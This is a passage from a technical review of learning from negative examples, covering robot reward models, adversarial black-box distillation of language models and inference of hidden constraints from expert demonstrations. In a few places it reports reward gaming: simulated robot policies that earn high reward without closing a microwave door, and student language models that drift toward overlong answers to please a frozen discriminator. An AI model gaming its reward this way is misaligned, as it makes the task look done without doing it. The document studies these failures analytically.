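Robometer had a similar weakness in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, where it barely distinguished the right drawer from a wrong one. Its comparisons between different instructions may be too easy. If one video shows a kitchen and the other an office, the model can match the instruction to the room without detecting which object the robot handled. Two videos of the same chest, with a different drawer opened in each, would be harder to tell apart and give a better near miss. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not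 cover rare or subtle failures.

### Objections to collecting more failures

One objection Tian and colleagues discuss is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents and failures on the internet. They reply that this material rarely shows robots and doesn't come with human judgements about which robot behaviour deserves a low score. The RoboReward results give the objection some support, since GPT-5 mini came second without training on that data set. But GPT-5 mini had helped to make the altered examples, and its error on the RoboArena runs was 0.862, against 0.768 for the larger RoboReward model.

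Another objection is that cameras miss the relevant information, such as grip force. Tian and colleagues answer that people can judge these runs without feeling the forces. Force sensors might still help with other failures. Liang and colleagues list grip and contact forces among the things Robometer can't detect until their effects are visible.

A third proposal is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, which would take less effort than collecting failures. Tian and colleagues reply that successes alone can't show how often a model accepts bad behaviour. A model that accepts 99% of successful runs might accept 1% of failed runs or 90% of them, and only testing it on failed runs would show which. An uncertainty estimate could flag scenes unlike anything in the training data, but a lid just above a table resembles scenes the model has already seen.

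Explicit rules, for instance in Signal Temporal Logic, could also replace learned rewards. Tian and colleagues agree that rules can be precise, easy to correct and less dependent on data, but think they are hard to write for every situation a robot might meet. A rule that the bowl must not move would have caught the collision with the lid, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand. Tian and colleagues expect future systems to combine rules with learned rewards.

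### A reward without negatives

Moment-to-moment scores remain weak. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on real robot videos. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to select or filter them, but scores during a run tracked its general progress more closely than the actual state of the task. RoboReward filtered completed runs well but was the worst at detecting when a robot undid something it had achieved. Clipping a run or giving it a new instruction doesn't produce examples of a robot undoing its work.

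Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, address this weakness with successful demonstrations alone. Their model turns each camera image into a long list of numbers. From the recent images and the instruction, it predicts how these numbers would change over the next half second in a successful run. The reward depends on how closely the actual change $u$ matches the predicted change $v$:

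$$a=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\qquad m=e^{-\left|\log(\|v\|/\|u\|)\right|},\qquad r=a\,m-0.3\,(1-m)$$

Here $a$ measures agreement in direction, from −1 to 1, and $m$ agreement in size, from 0 to 1.

| Actual change compared with the prediction | $a$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction and size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same direction, half or twice the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| At right angles, same size | 0 | 1 | 0 |
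| Almost no change | any | near 0 | about −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A robot that stalls near its goal therefore loses reward, whereas a progress score could stay high. The reward should also fall if a lid pushes a bowl across the table, because the model didn't predict that change in the image. A light touch that hardly changes the image would have little effect on the reward.

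Zhang and colleagues tested how well the average reward of a run separates successes from failures in 400 real robot runs. Dream2Reward reached an AUROC of 0.95 and Robometer 0.93, while Robo-Dopamine did worse than guessing, at 0.41. However, 200 of the 234 successful runs were human demonstrations, and all 166 failures came from a policy. A score that could tell only whether a person or a policy was controlling the robot would reach

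$$\frac{200}{234}\times 1+\frac{34}{234}\times 0.5\approx 0.93$$

The high values are therefore weak evidence that either model recognises failure. Another check avoids this problem by scoring the same successful videos with a wrong instruction, and Dream2Reward's rewards fell as they should.

Policy training provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained policies in simulation to close a microwave door, then looked at the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest rewards. Policies trained with Dream2Reward always succeeded at these checkpoints, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The Robo-Dopamine policies had therefore learned to earn high rewards without closing the door.

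On four real tasks, policies that used Dream2Reward's scores succeeded in 69 of 200 trials, compared with 56 for Robometer, 45 for Robo-Dopamine and 34 for plain imitation. The advantage over imitation is clear, but the advantage over Robometer is less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time if the two policies were equally good.

Training without negative examples also has drawbacks. Dream2Reward predicts one movement for each situation. If demonstrators sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a robot that takes the side the model didn't predict could get a low or negative reward for acceptable behaviour. After a mistake, the robot may also be in a situation that no demonstration contains, and the prediction then depends on how the network extrapolates. This worked well in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, where the reward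 rose again when a robot recovered from a missed grasp.

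## Language models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers

Flawed answers from a language model are plentiful, unlike robot failures, so the difficulty is deciding which answers to use as negative examples and how long to keep them.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the student's developers can see only the teacher's written answers, as with most commercial models. The teacher is the expert, and its answers are the demonstrations. The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which fine-tunes the student to reproduce those answers. But the student then practises only on continuing the teacher's text, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

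Ye and colleagues instead let the student write its own answers and train a discriminator to score them. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output, which turns a question and an answer into a single number $D$. For a teacher answer $y_T$ and a student answer $y_S$ to the same question, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

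Here $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer is the teacher's. If the teacher's answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. Every student answer counts as the worse of its pair, even when it is better, so some negatives are mislabelled.

The student then learns to raise its own scores. It writes eight answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage. This is the answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Only the differences between the eight answers' scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

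### Freezing the discriminator or retraining it

Ye and colleagues used 200,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, with answers from GPT-5-Chat. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a student on those answers, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its output. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the test questions average 329.

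In the other version, the discriminator kept training on the student's latest answers, and the student didn't drift in this way. Ye and colleagues report that training stayed stable for thousands of steps, although the settings for their main runs imply about 1,600 steps after the initial fine-tuning.

They don't investigate why the frozen discriminator favoured long answers, but the stop-line example suggests a reason. Students fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 318 to 329 tokens on the test questions, slightly fewer than GPT-5-Chat itself, so a little extra length was weak evidence that the teacher had written an answer. If few or none of the negatives were extremely long, nothing in the data kept the score from rising further with length, just as no bad example kept the car from stopping 40 metres early. When the discriminator keeps training, the first overlong answers become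 negatives, and it soon stops scoring such answers highly.

The table shows the main results for the retrained discriminator. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test question, then scored both the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The figures give the student's score as a percentage of the two scores combined, so 50 means the student and the reference scored the same.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | Trained with discriminator | Average length with discriminator (tokens) |
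|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. The differences look small partly because of the scale. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a rise from 49.2 to 50.8 means the student's mark goes from about 7.7 to 8.3. On three other sets of questions, training with the discriminator raised every student's score, while fine-tuning often made little difference and sometimes lowered it. Human raters compared three of the discriminator-trained students with the untrained and fine-tuned versions of the same models. In almost every comparison, they preferred the discriminator-trained version more than half the time and the other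 version less than 30% of the time.

Retraining the discriminator didn't fully remove the drift towards long answers. All five students' answers were 13% to 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's on these questions. For each experiment, Ye and colleagues considered only saved versions of the student whose answers had an acceptable length, and picked the one with the best GPT-4o score. The table therefore leaves out any versions whose answers were too long. If GPT-4o tends to prefer longer answers, some of the improvement may come from length alone.

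The discriminator also has to suit the student. When the 7-billion-parameter student skipped the initial fine-tuning, its final score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could tell the student from the teacher too easily. This resembles the density-chasm problem, where a classifier learns little from negatives that are very unlike the expert's behaviour. The 3-billion student scored lower with a 7-billion discriminator (47.8) than with one of its own size (48.9).

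### Faults that drop out of the data

A discriminator trained only on the student's latest answers loses its examples of any fault the student has stopped showing. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a student whose bad answers change from made-up facts to unhelpful refusals. The table adds invented numbers to their example, using the earlier result that the best discriminator scores an answer by how common it is among the expert's answers relative to the negatives.

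| Kind of answer | Teacher | Latest student | Earlier students | Ratio with fresh negatives only | Ratio with half the negatives from earlier students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 30% | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Made-up facts | 5% | 1% | 60% | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Refusal | 5% | 69% | 10% | 0.07 | 0.13 |

With only fresh negatives, made-up facts get the highest score, because the teacher produces them five times as often as the latest student does. Training would therefore push the student back towards making up facts. These would then reappear among the fresh negatives, and their score would fall again. The error would correct itself each time, but the student could keep repeating the cycle. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), in which a discriminator learns to tell a language model's answers from human ones, lists such cycling and the discriminator's forgetting as common failures of adversarial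 training.

Ma and colleagues counter the forgetting with a pool of 4,096 stored comparisons, each consisting of a question, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Once the pool is full, half of every batch of 256 comparisons comes from it instead of from fresh ones, so the discriminator trains on the same amount of data as before. The student still learns only from its fresh answers.

In the earlier example with two kinds of answer, the teacher gives the better kind 80% of the time, the latest student 20% and earlier students 50%. When all the negatives come from the latest student, the better kind outscores the other by log 16, or 2.77. If earlier students supply half of the negatives, the better kind makes up 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the negatives and the other kind 0.65. The ratio of the teacher's share to the negatives' share is then 0.8/0.35 = 2.29 for the better kind and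 0.2/0.65 = 0.31 for the other, and the gap in scores shrinks to log 7.43, or 2.01.

A smaller gap has no effect on the student by itself, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If two of the eight answers are of the better kind, they each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Ma and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as protection against overreacting to one version of the student, but they acknowledge that the pool affects the student only when it changes the order of the answers or their relative spacing. In the example with made-up facts, it changes both.

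### How long to keep old answers

New comparisons replace the oldest ones in the pool, which by Ma and colleagues' count covers only the last 16 steps of a 748-step run. If the student stops making up facts for longer than that, examples of made-up facts disappear from the pool too.

*Right in the Right Way* describes a method that keeps negatives in use for longer than Ma and colleagues' pool does. Half of each batch comes from the model's most recent answers and half from a random sample of all the answers that have qualified as negatives so far. With a batch of 256 and a run of 748 steps, the last batch would still contain about three comparisons from the first 16 steps, whereas Ma and colleagues' pool would contain none. Liu and colleagues kept every negative, which was practical because they had only hundreds of traces.

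Old answers also bias the reward away from what suits the latest student. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool gives a more accurate reward if it reduces the variance of the estimate by more than the squared bias it adds. Suppose the variance is 1.0 with fresh negatives and 0.6 with the pool. If the pool adds a squared bias of 0.2, the total error falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If it adds 0.5, the error rises to 1.1. The proof assumes that the reduction in variance is larger than the squared bias, and the paper doesn't measure either one.

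The proof also defines accuracy as closeness to the ideal reward for fresh negatives. In the example with made-up facts, that reward ranks made-up facts first. The proof therefore supports using the pool to smooth out chance variation between batches, but not to remedy forgetting.

### What the pool achieved

Ma and colleagues trained two students with and without the pool, three times each. Both versions of each student started from the same fine-tuned model. Three other language models judged the answers on the same scale as before, where 50 means equal to a reference. The table gives averages over four sets of test questions.

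| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B, fresh negatives | Qwen2.5 7B, with pool | Llama 3.1 8B, fresh negatives | Llama 3.1 8B, with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and question set, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. As Ma and colleagues point out, this is weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments because the comparisons share questions, reference answers and marking instructions. All three judges also marked the same student answers, and three training runs per method are too few to measure reliably how much the results vary between runs.

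The measured improvement also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. On the test questions most like the training data, training with fresh negatives raised the Qwen student's score by 0.5 points with Qwen3.5 as judge and by 3.4 points with Gemma. That 2.9-point difference is larger than the average gain from the pool. Ma and colleagues report no human ratings or answer lengths, so it's unclear whether the students with the pool wrote better answers or only longer ones.

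They also measured the discriminator's accuracy, or how often it scored the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer, just before each of its 748 updates. In one run with fresh negatives, accuracy averaged 89% but fell below 50% six times, meaning the discriminator rated most of the student's answers above the teacher's. With the pool, accuracy averaged 90% and fell below 50% once.

Even without the pool, the discriminator failed in this way at fewer than 1% of updates, and its accuracy never fell below 41%. A difference of five dips between two runs could easily be chance. Since each student writes its own negatives, the run with fewer dips could also reflect a difference between the students rather than a better discriminator.

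Another test suggests that the pool does change what the discriminator rewards. Ma and colleagues had the two final discriminators score the same 1,024 answers, eight for each of 128 questions. The two rankings of each question's eight answers had an average correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. But this doesn't show that the pool's discriminator is less prone to forgetting old faults. To test forgetting directly, researchers could save examples of a fault, wait until the student had stopped showing it, and check whether the discriminator still gave those examples low scores.

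The paper doesn't include a frozen discriminator. Judging by Ye and colleagues' experiment, retraining matters far more than storing old answers. Retraining kept the answers usable and stopped them from growing uncontrollably long, while storing old answers added a point or two to the score.

### Telling the models apart without ranking the answers

The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, but the student learns from the differences among its own eight answers. Using different negative examples can't fix this mismatch. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, prove that for any given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

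Suppose the discriminator scores the teacher's answer 2 and two student answers 0 each, giving an average loss of 0.127. If one student answer is better than the other and the discriminator scores them 1 and −1 instead, the average loss rises to 0.181. Training thus penalises the distinction that the student needs to improve. The average student score and the teacher's score also change during training, so the student scores won't necessarily collapse completely to a single value.

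When the scores in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies small differences, including noise. When Cui and colleagues ran Ye and colleagues' method for 1,500 steps, about 8.5% of the groups had a spread of scores less than 15% of the overall spread at the same step, and this share hardly changed during the run. In a smaller test, generating more answers per question or using more questions per step did little to make such groups less common.

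Their remedy adds a penalty while the discriminator trains, which pulls the eight scores towards a fixed pattern of spacing. It then stretches the larger differences between the scores before the student learns from them. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 50.2 with this method and 48.4 with Ye and colleagues' method. Its answers averaged 328 tokens with this method, almost exactly the teacher's length, and 438 with Ye and colleagues' method.

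However, nearly equal scores may not be the whole explanation. With the spacing penalty alone, the student scored 47.5 after one pass through the data, worse than without the penalty, and did better only after a second pass. The penalty also requires eight different scores for eight answers, even if they are equally good.

A test on 500 mathematics problems used automatic answer checking, which avoids the weaknesses of a language-model judge. A student with 1.5 billion parameters solved 46.4% of the problems before distillation, 44.0% after training with Ye and colleagues' method and 49.6% with the remedy. Only 3.4% of the training questions involved mathematics, so the test mainly measures whether distillation preserved a skill the student already had.

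In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained student models on mathematics problems, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. A discriminator raised the student's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 24.2% to 27.5%. Accuracy reached 62.5% when GPT-5.2 itself gave each student answer an overall grade, and 65.0% when it compared several of its own answers with the student's, wrote a list of criteria and checked each student answer against them.

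Hong and colleagues argue that methods such as the discriminator give weak feedback because a single score doesn't show what an answer lacks. Their results suggest that this is only a small part of the problem, since a single grade from GPT-5.2 did almost as well as the criteria. A more likely cause is that the discriminator only has to identify which model wrote an answer, and phrasing or layout may be enough for that. It therefore treats all student solutions as negatives, even correct ones. Grading by the teacher avoids this but requires access to the teacher throughout training, whereas Ye and colleagues collect the teacher's answers once at the start.

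When a program can check whether an answer is correct, the discriminator doesn't need to learn correctness. *Right in the Right Way* trains the discriminator to distinguish human answers from model answers, using only model answers that have passed such a check, so it has to learn differences other than correctness. Because its negatives include no wrong answers, the method depends on the checker to keep rejecting them.

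## Inferring hidden constraints from cheaper routes the expert did not take

The distillation methods got negatives by labelling whatever the student wrote, but an expert's own choices can also supply them, as with the driver who waits at a red light. Suppose the expert minimises a known cost, such as time or distance, while obeying a constraint that the learner doesn't know. If a lower-cost route to the same goal were allowed, the expert would have taken it. So every lower-cost route that is physically possible must break the constraint and can serve as a negative example. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used this deduction to find constraints that hold across many tasks.

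### Three walks across a small room

In an invented example, a robot moves through a room of 18 cells, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Some cells are forbidden, and the expert reaches each goal in as few steps as possible without entering them. Its route from A1 to F2 takes eight steps, numbered in the table.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
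| 2 | | 2 | | | 7 | 8 (goal) |
| 1 | start | 1 | | | | |

Six steps would be enough, five to the right and one up. There are six such routes, one for each column in which the robot can step up, and each must cross a forbidden cell. The cells that the expert used are allowed. The only other cells on the route that steps up in column B are C2 and D2, so at least one of them must be forbidden. The route that steps up in column D shows that at least one of C1, D1 and D2 is forbidden, and the route that steps up in column E shows the same for C1, D1 and E1. The other three routes add no further constraints.

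No single forbidden cell explains all of this, so at least two are forbidden. Five pairs would explain it: C1 and C2, C1 and D2, D1 and C2, D1 and D2, or E1 and D2.

On a second walk, the expert goes from C3 straight down to C1. No route is shorter, so this walk yields no negatives, but it shows that C1 and C2 are allowed. D2 must therefore be forbidden, and so must D1 or E1. On a third walk, from C1 to E1, the expert takes six steps, going up to row 3 and down again. The direct route takes only two steps and crosses only D1, so D1 is forbidden.

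| Walks seen | Cells known to be allowed | Cells known to be forbidden | Undecided cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | none | 9 |
| First and second | 11 | D2 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | D1, D2 | 4 |

The four undecided cells are A2, A3, F1 and F3. The expert never entered them, but D1 and D2 already explain every detour.

The learner can infer more if it assumes a shape for the forbidden area. If the forbidden cells form a single rectangle, only three rectangles fit the first walk: C1 with C2, D1 with D2, or all four cells. The second walk rules out all but D1 with D2. From two walks, the learner can therefore infer that every other cell is allowed, including cells the expert never entered.

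### Finding the unsafe region for a robot arm

A robot arm has infinitely many movements cheaper than the expert's, so nobody can list them all. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) samples them with a method called hit-and-run. It starts from one cheaper movement, changes the controls by a random amount in a random direction, and repeats. Each new movement must still be physically possible and cheaper than the expert's, with the same start and goal. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over all such movements. Checking them takes only a simulator, so the method works even when the robot's equations of motion are unknown.

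For many costs, such as path length, each stretch of an optimal route is itself the lowest-cost route between its endpoints. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample lower-cost alternatives to short stretches. These are more informative because they contain fewer states that could violate the hidden constraint.

The next step is to find an unsafe region that explains the samples. Let $g(k,\theta)$ be positive when state $k$ is safe and zero or negative when it is unsafe, where the parameters $\theta$ might be the sides of a box. The learner looks for a $\theta$ with

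$$g(k,\theta)>0\ \text{ for every state } k \text{ in the demonstrations,}$$
$$g(k,\theta)\le 0\ \text{ for at least one state } k \text{ in each cheaper movement.}$$

Chou and colleagues solve this as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are yes-or-no choices about which state in each movement to treat as breaking the constraint.

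Usually many possible unsafe regions fit the data. To classify a state, Chou and colleagues use a solver to look for a fitting region that excludes it. If there is none, the state is guaranteed unsafe. If no fitting region includes the state, it is guaranteed safe, and otherwise it stays undecided. When the family of shapes is known, these guarantees hold because the true region is always one of those that fit. A planner that uses only guaranteed safe states will therefore never break the constraint, though it may avoid a lot of harmless space. For continuous movements, which have to be cut into time steps first, the guaranteed unsafe region can extend beyond the true one by a limited distance.

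The guarantee fails if the family of shapes is too simple. In one test, the true region was a U made of three boxes. After two demonstrations, two boxes still explained the data, and the method wrongly classified some safe space as unsafe. Allowing more boxes than necessary restores the guarantee but leaves more states undecided. The data can't show how many boxes are enough, because the demonstrations may never come near part of the region.

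The assumed shape also determines what the method can learn about the inside of an unsafe region. A robot must cross the edge to reach the middle, so an unsafe edge is enough to explain why the expert didn't take a more efficient route through the region. The method can classify points deeper inside than the robot can move in one time step only by relying on the assumed shape.

| Experiment | Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Time to sample negatives | Result |
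|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with seven joints | Range of positions and angles for the hand | 7, computed | 12.5 minutes | Almost exact |
| The same arm, moved by a person in virtual reality | The same kind of range | 5 | 9 minutes | Close, slightly too tight |
| Quadrotor | Limits on three rotation speeds | 2, computed | 8.5 minutes | Exact |
| Arm pushing a block | Forbidden rectangle for the block's centre | 2, made by hand | 2 hours each | Close |

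All the experiments ran in simulation or virtual reality, and solving the integer program took about 1 to 12 seconds. Apart from the virtual-reality experiment, every guaranteed verdict was correct. A neural network trained on the same movements was less accurate in the robot experiments. Chou and colleagues note that in the pushing task it failed to learn that one unsafe state is enough to make a movement bad. The network did about as well as their method in a test with a diagonal region, which boxes fit poorly.

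These results come from favourable conditions. Accuracy was measured only on the states that the method classified, and the region's box shape was specified in advance in all the robot experiments. Chou and colleagues also picked demonstrations that were informative about the constraint. When they used random starts and goals for the U-shaped region, coverage grew more slowly, over 35 demonstrations. Many of these routes never came near the region, so they showed that a lot of space was safe but revealed few forbidden shortcuts.

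### Careless experts and wrong costs

Suppose the room has no forbidden cells and the expert simply wandered on the first walk. The deduction then invents two forbidden cells, because all the six-step routes become mislabelled negatives. If the expert's cost is known to be at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible cost, Chou and colleagues count a route as negative only when its cost is below

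$$\frac{c_{\text{expert}}}{1+\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the limit for the first walk is 8/1.5 = 5.3 steps. No six-step route is below it, so we can no longer deduce from this walk that anything is forbidden. The limit for the third walk is 6/1.5 = 4 steps. The two-step route is still below it, so D1 is still forbidden, but D2 becomes undecided. A larger allowance for mistakes makes false deductions less likely but leaves the boundary looser.

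In the virtual-reality experiment, nobody knew exactly how far the person was from optimal. Chou and colleagues therefore used as negative examples only movements whose cost was less than 90% of the person's, which allows for an expert about 11% above the optimum. They also let the solver ignore some negative examples when no region could explain them all. With the first few demonstrations, the learned rule forbade some values of one rotation angle, although the true rule allowed them all. Adding the fifth demonstration, in which the person turned the hand to the ends of that range, removed most of the error.

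A wrong cost can do the same damage, though Chou and colleagues don't test this. Their proof requires every sampled route to contain an unsafe state. Suppose D1 and D2 are allowed but covered in thick carpet, so each takes as long to cross as six ordinary cells. An expert who minimises time will walk exactly the three routes above. A learner that counts steps will then conclude that D1 and D2 are forbidden, and if somebody later blocks D3, its robot will treat the far side of the room as unreachable. Overestimating the cost of a forbidden shortcut loosens the boundary instead, because the shortcut never becomes a negative. Chou and colleagues assume the cost is known so that they can distinguish a forbidden state from an allowed one with a high cost.

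### States an unconstrained robot would visit

In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) label individual states instead of whole routes. They train a policy in a model of the environment that has no constraint, then look for states that this policy visits but experts avoid. To find them, they train a neural network to compress and reconstruct the experts' states. The network reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so a large error suggests a forbidden state. A second network then learns a readable rule that separates these states from the experts'.

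This can label too many states as negatives. If the unconstrained robot in the grid walks along row 1 to F1 and then steps up, it passes through C1, D1, E1 and F1. The expert entered none of these on the first walk, so all four would become negatives, although only D1 is forbidden. Chou and colleagues' program would require only that at least one of the four is unsafe.

Baert and colleagues report one preliminary experiment, in which a simulated agent crosses a square area with an inaccessible part. The learned rule forbade positions with $x < 10.9$ and $y > 7.6$. Its overlap with the true region was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap fell to 0.81 when 10% of the expert trajectories ignored the constraint, to 0.67 at 20% and to 0.40 at 30%. Baert and colleagues consider the method robust up to 20%, but at 20% the limit on $y$ had already dropped to 4.4, which forbids a good deal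 of extra space. At 30% the limit rose to 13.8, which leaves much of the forbidden region open, so bad demonstrations can move the boundary in either direction.

### Guessing labels that explain a detour

An expert who is only usually competent doesn't prove that a shortcut is forbidden, but a detour can still make that likely. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, measure how surprising a demonstration is under a candidate task as

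$$h = -\ln \Pr(\text{demonstration} \mid \text{task})$$

The probability comes from a model of an agent that usually succeeds at the task but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. Each candidate task is a finite automaton, a small diagram of states and arrows that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. The search repeats three steps:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. At the start there are none.
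2. Calculate how surprising the demonstrations would be if this were the task.
3. Find a path whose label, if reversed, should make the demonstrations less surprising, and add the path to the examples with the reversed label.

The search favours small automata that make the demonstrations likely. It sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum, and it can later remove a label it guessed.

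In the main example, an agent has to reach a yellow tile and avoid red ones. It slips onto a blue tile, then goes out of its way to visit a brown one before heading for yellow. This detour would be odd if the task were just to reach yellow. Labelling the direct path from blue to yellow as a failure leads to a better explanation, which is that the agent must visit brown before yellow once it has touched blue. If the detour had a probability of 1% under the first task and 40% under the second, its surprise would fall from 4.6 to 0.9 nats.

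Given the rules about red and yellow and a single unfinished demonstration, the search found a good automaton in fewer than six iterations. In a second experiment it had two complete demonstrations and no rules, and again learned the rule about blue and brown. Over 100 iterations it beat a search that tried automata in order of size and a version that chose at random where to change a path. But these are small grid worlds, and the learned automata differ from the true one in ways that hardly affect behaviour there. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that no demonstration can reveal a rule against a colour that doesn't appear in the grid.

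### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

After the first walk, a learner could forbid all nine cells that the expert didn't enter. This rule fits the data perfectly, since it accepts the expert's route and rejects all six cheaper ones. It also does no harm on that task, because the expert's route remains open. But a robot that follows it can't fetch anything from C1, even though C1 is allowed. Like a loose boundary, one that is too tight is hard to detect because the error concerns behaviour that appears in no example.

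Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain how a learner can end up with such a rule. Their constraint $c$ gives each combination of state and action a penalty. In each round, a policy earns as much reward as it can without incurring more penalty than the expert. The learner then chooses a new constraint that makes

$$\sum_i \bigl[J(\pi_i,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\bigr]$$

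as large as possible, apart from a term that keeps the choice stable. $J(\pi_i,c)$ is the total penalty that the policy from round $i$ can expect, and $J(\pi_E,c)$ is the expert's. The new constraint therefore penalises whatever the policies do and the expert doesn't.

That works well if the policies visit only states that bring them more reward. But many training methods deliberately keep policies somewhat random, so they occasionally visit every state they can reach. If a policy spends 2% of its time in A3 and the expert never goes there, penalising A3 widens the gap between them. This pushes the learner to forbid A3 even though no shortcut leads through it.

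Kim and colleagues address this by using demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. In their example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Each task has its own known reward, and the learner considers only constraints that the experts satisfy on every task.

In the grid, a learner that forbids all unvisited cells would forbid nine after the first walk but only six after all three. Errands ending at A2, A3, F1 and F3 would lead it to allow the last four harmless cells, but a hundred more recordings of the first walk would not add any. D1 and D2 would stay forbidden after any number of errands, because a careful expert never enters them. Varied tasks therefore expand the allowed area only where the expert has a reason to go. To prove that a cell is forbidden, the learner also needs tasks in which crossing it would otherwise have been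 the better route.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that a policy trained under the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and, given enough rounds, violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. These results do not cover other tasks. One condition sufficient to identify the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 18 × 4 = 72 for the small room. The constraint must also prevent each expert from earning a higher reward. Kim and colleagues call this condition strong. In simulation, they recovered the true constraint on some tasks by allowing only simple forms.

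In the same year, Lindner and colleagues proposed a method that accepted a tight boundary around the demonstrations. According to Kim and colleagues, it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner only mix demonstrated trajectories. It doesn't require knowing the expert's reward, but a robot limited to such mixtures may do very badly on a new task.

### Constraints on the order of events

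A penalty on single states and actions can't express a rule such as "avoid blue until you have reached green", because entering blue is wrong before reaching green and fine afterwards. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, adapt Kim and colleagues' method to learn formulas in a temporal logic similar to STL. A genetic algorithm recombines and alters formulas, keeping the best, to search for one that every demonstration satisfies and that as many policy trajectories as possible violate. A new policy is then trained to get the highest reward under this formula, and its trajectories are added to the negative examples for the next round.

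The crosswalk method of Liu and colleagues also uses the policy's own behaviour as negative examples, but it trains the policy only to satisfy the formula. Training a policy to maximise a known reward pushes it towards shortcuts that earn more reward, and these are the behaviours from which a constraint can be deduced. Cho and colleagues also penalise long formulas, which discourages a formula that lists every untaken behaviour as forbidden.

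The table shows one learned formula for each of four simulated tasks. To test the formulas themselves, Cho and colleagues looked only at trajectories that satisfied the learned formula and counted how many broke the true rule.

| True rule | Broke the true rule | Reward (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
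| Press on the surface between two points, but not before | 0% | 0.97 |
| Keep a peg in contact with the gripper and the hole during insertion | 11.2% | 0.95 |

The middle column measures how loose the formulas are in practice. The paper has no matching measure of tightness. A low reward could mean that a formula forbids something useful or that the policy was poorly trained.

Cho and colleagues then trained new policies under the learned constraints in changed surroundings, such as holes tilted at steeper angles. Their method had the lowest violation rates on all four tasks. The rates for the five other methods, including Kim and colleagues', were above 85.9%, with one exception on the pressing task. But on the peg task, policies trained with Cho and colleagues' method still broke the true rule in 63.3% of trajectories, mostly by small amounts. Cho and colleagues partly blame the training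 method, which can trade small violations for more reward. The 11.2% in the table supports this, since it suggests that most violations came from policies disobeying the learned formula rather than from gaps in it.

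## Learning temporal rules from good examples alone or with a teacher's labels

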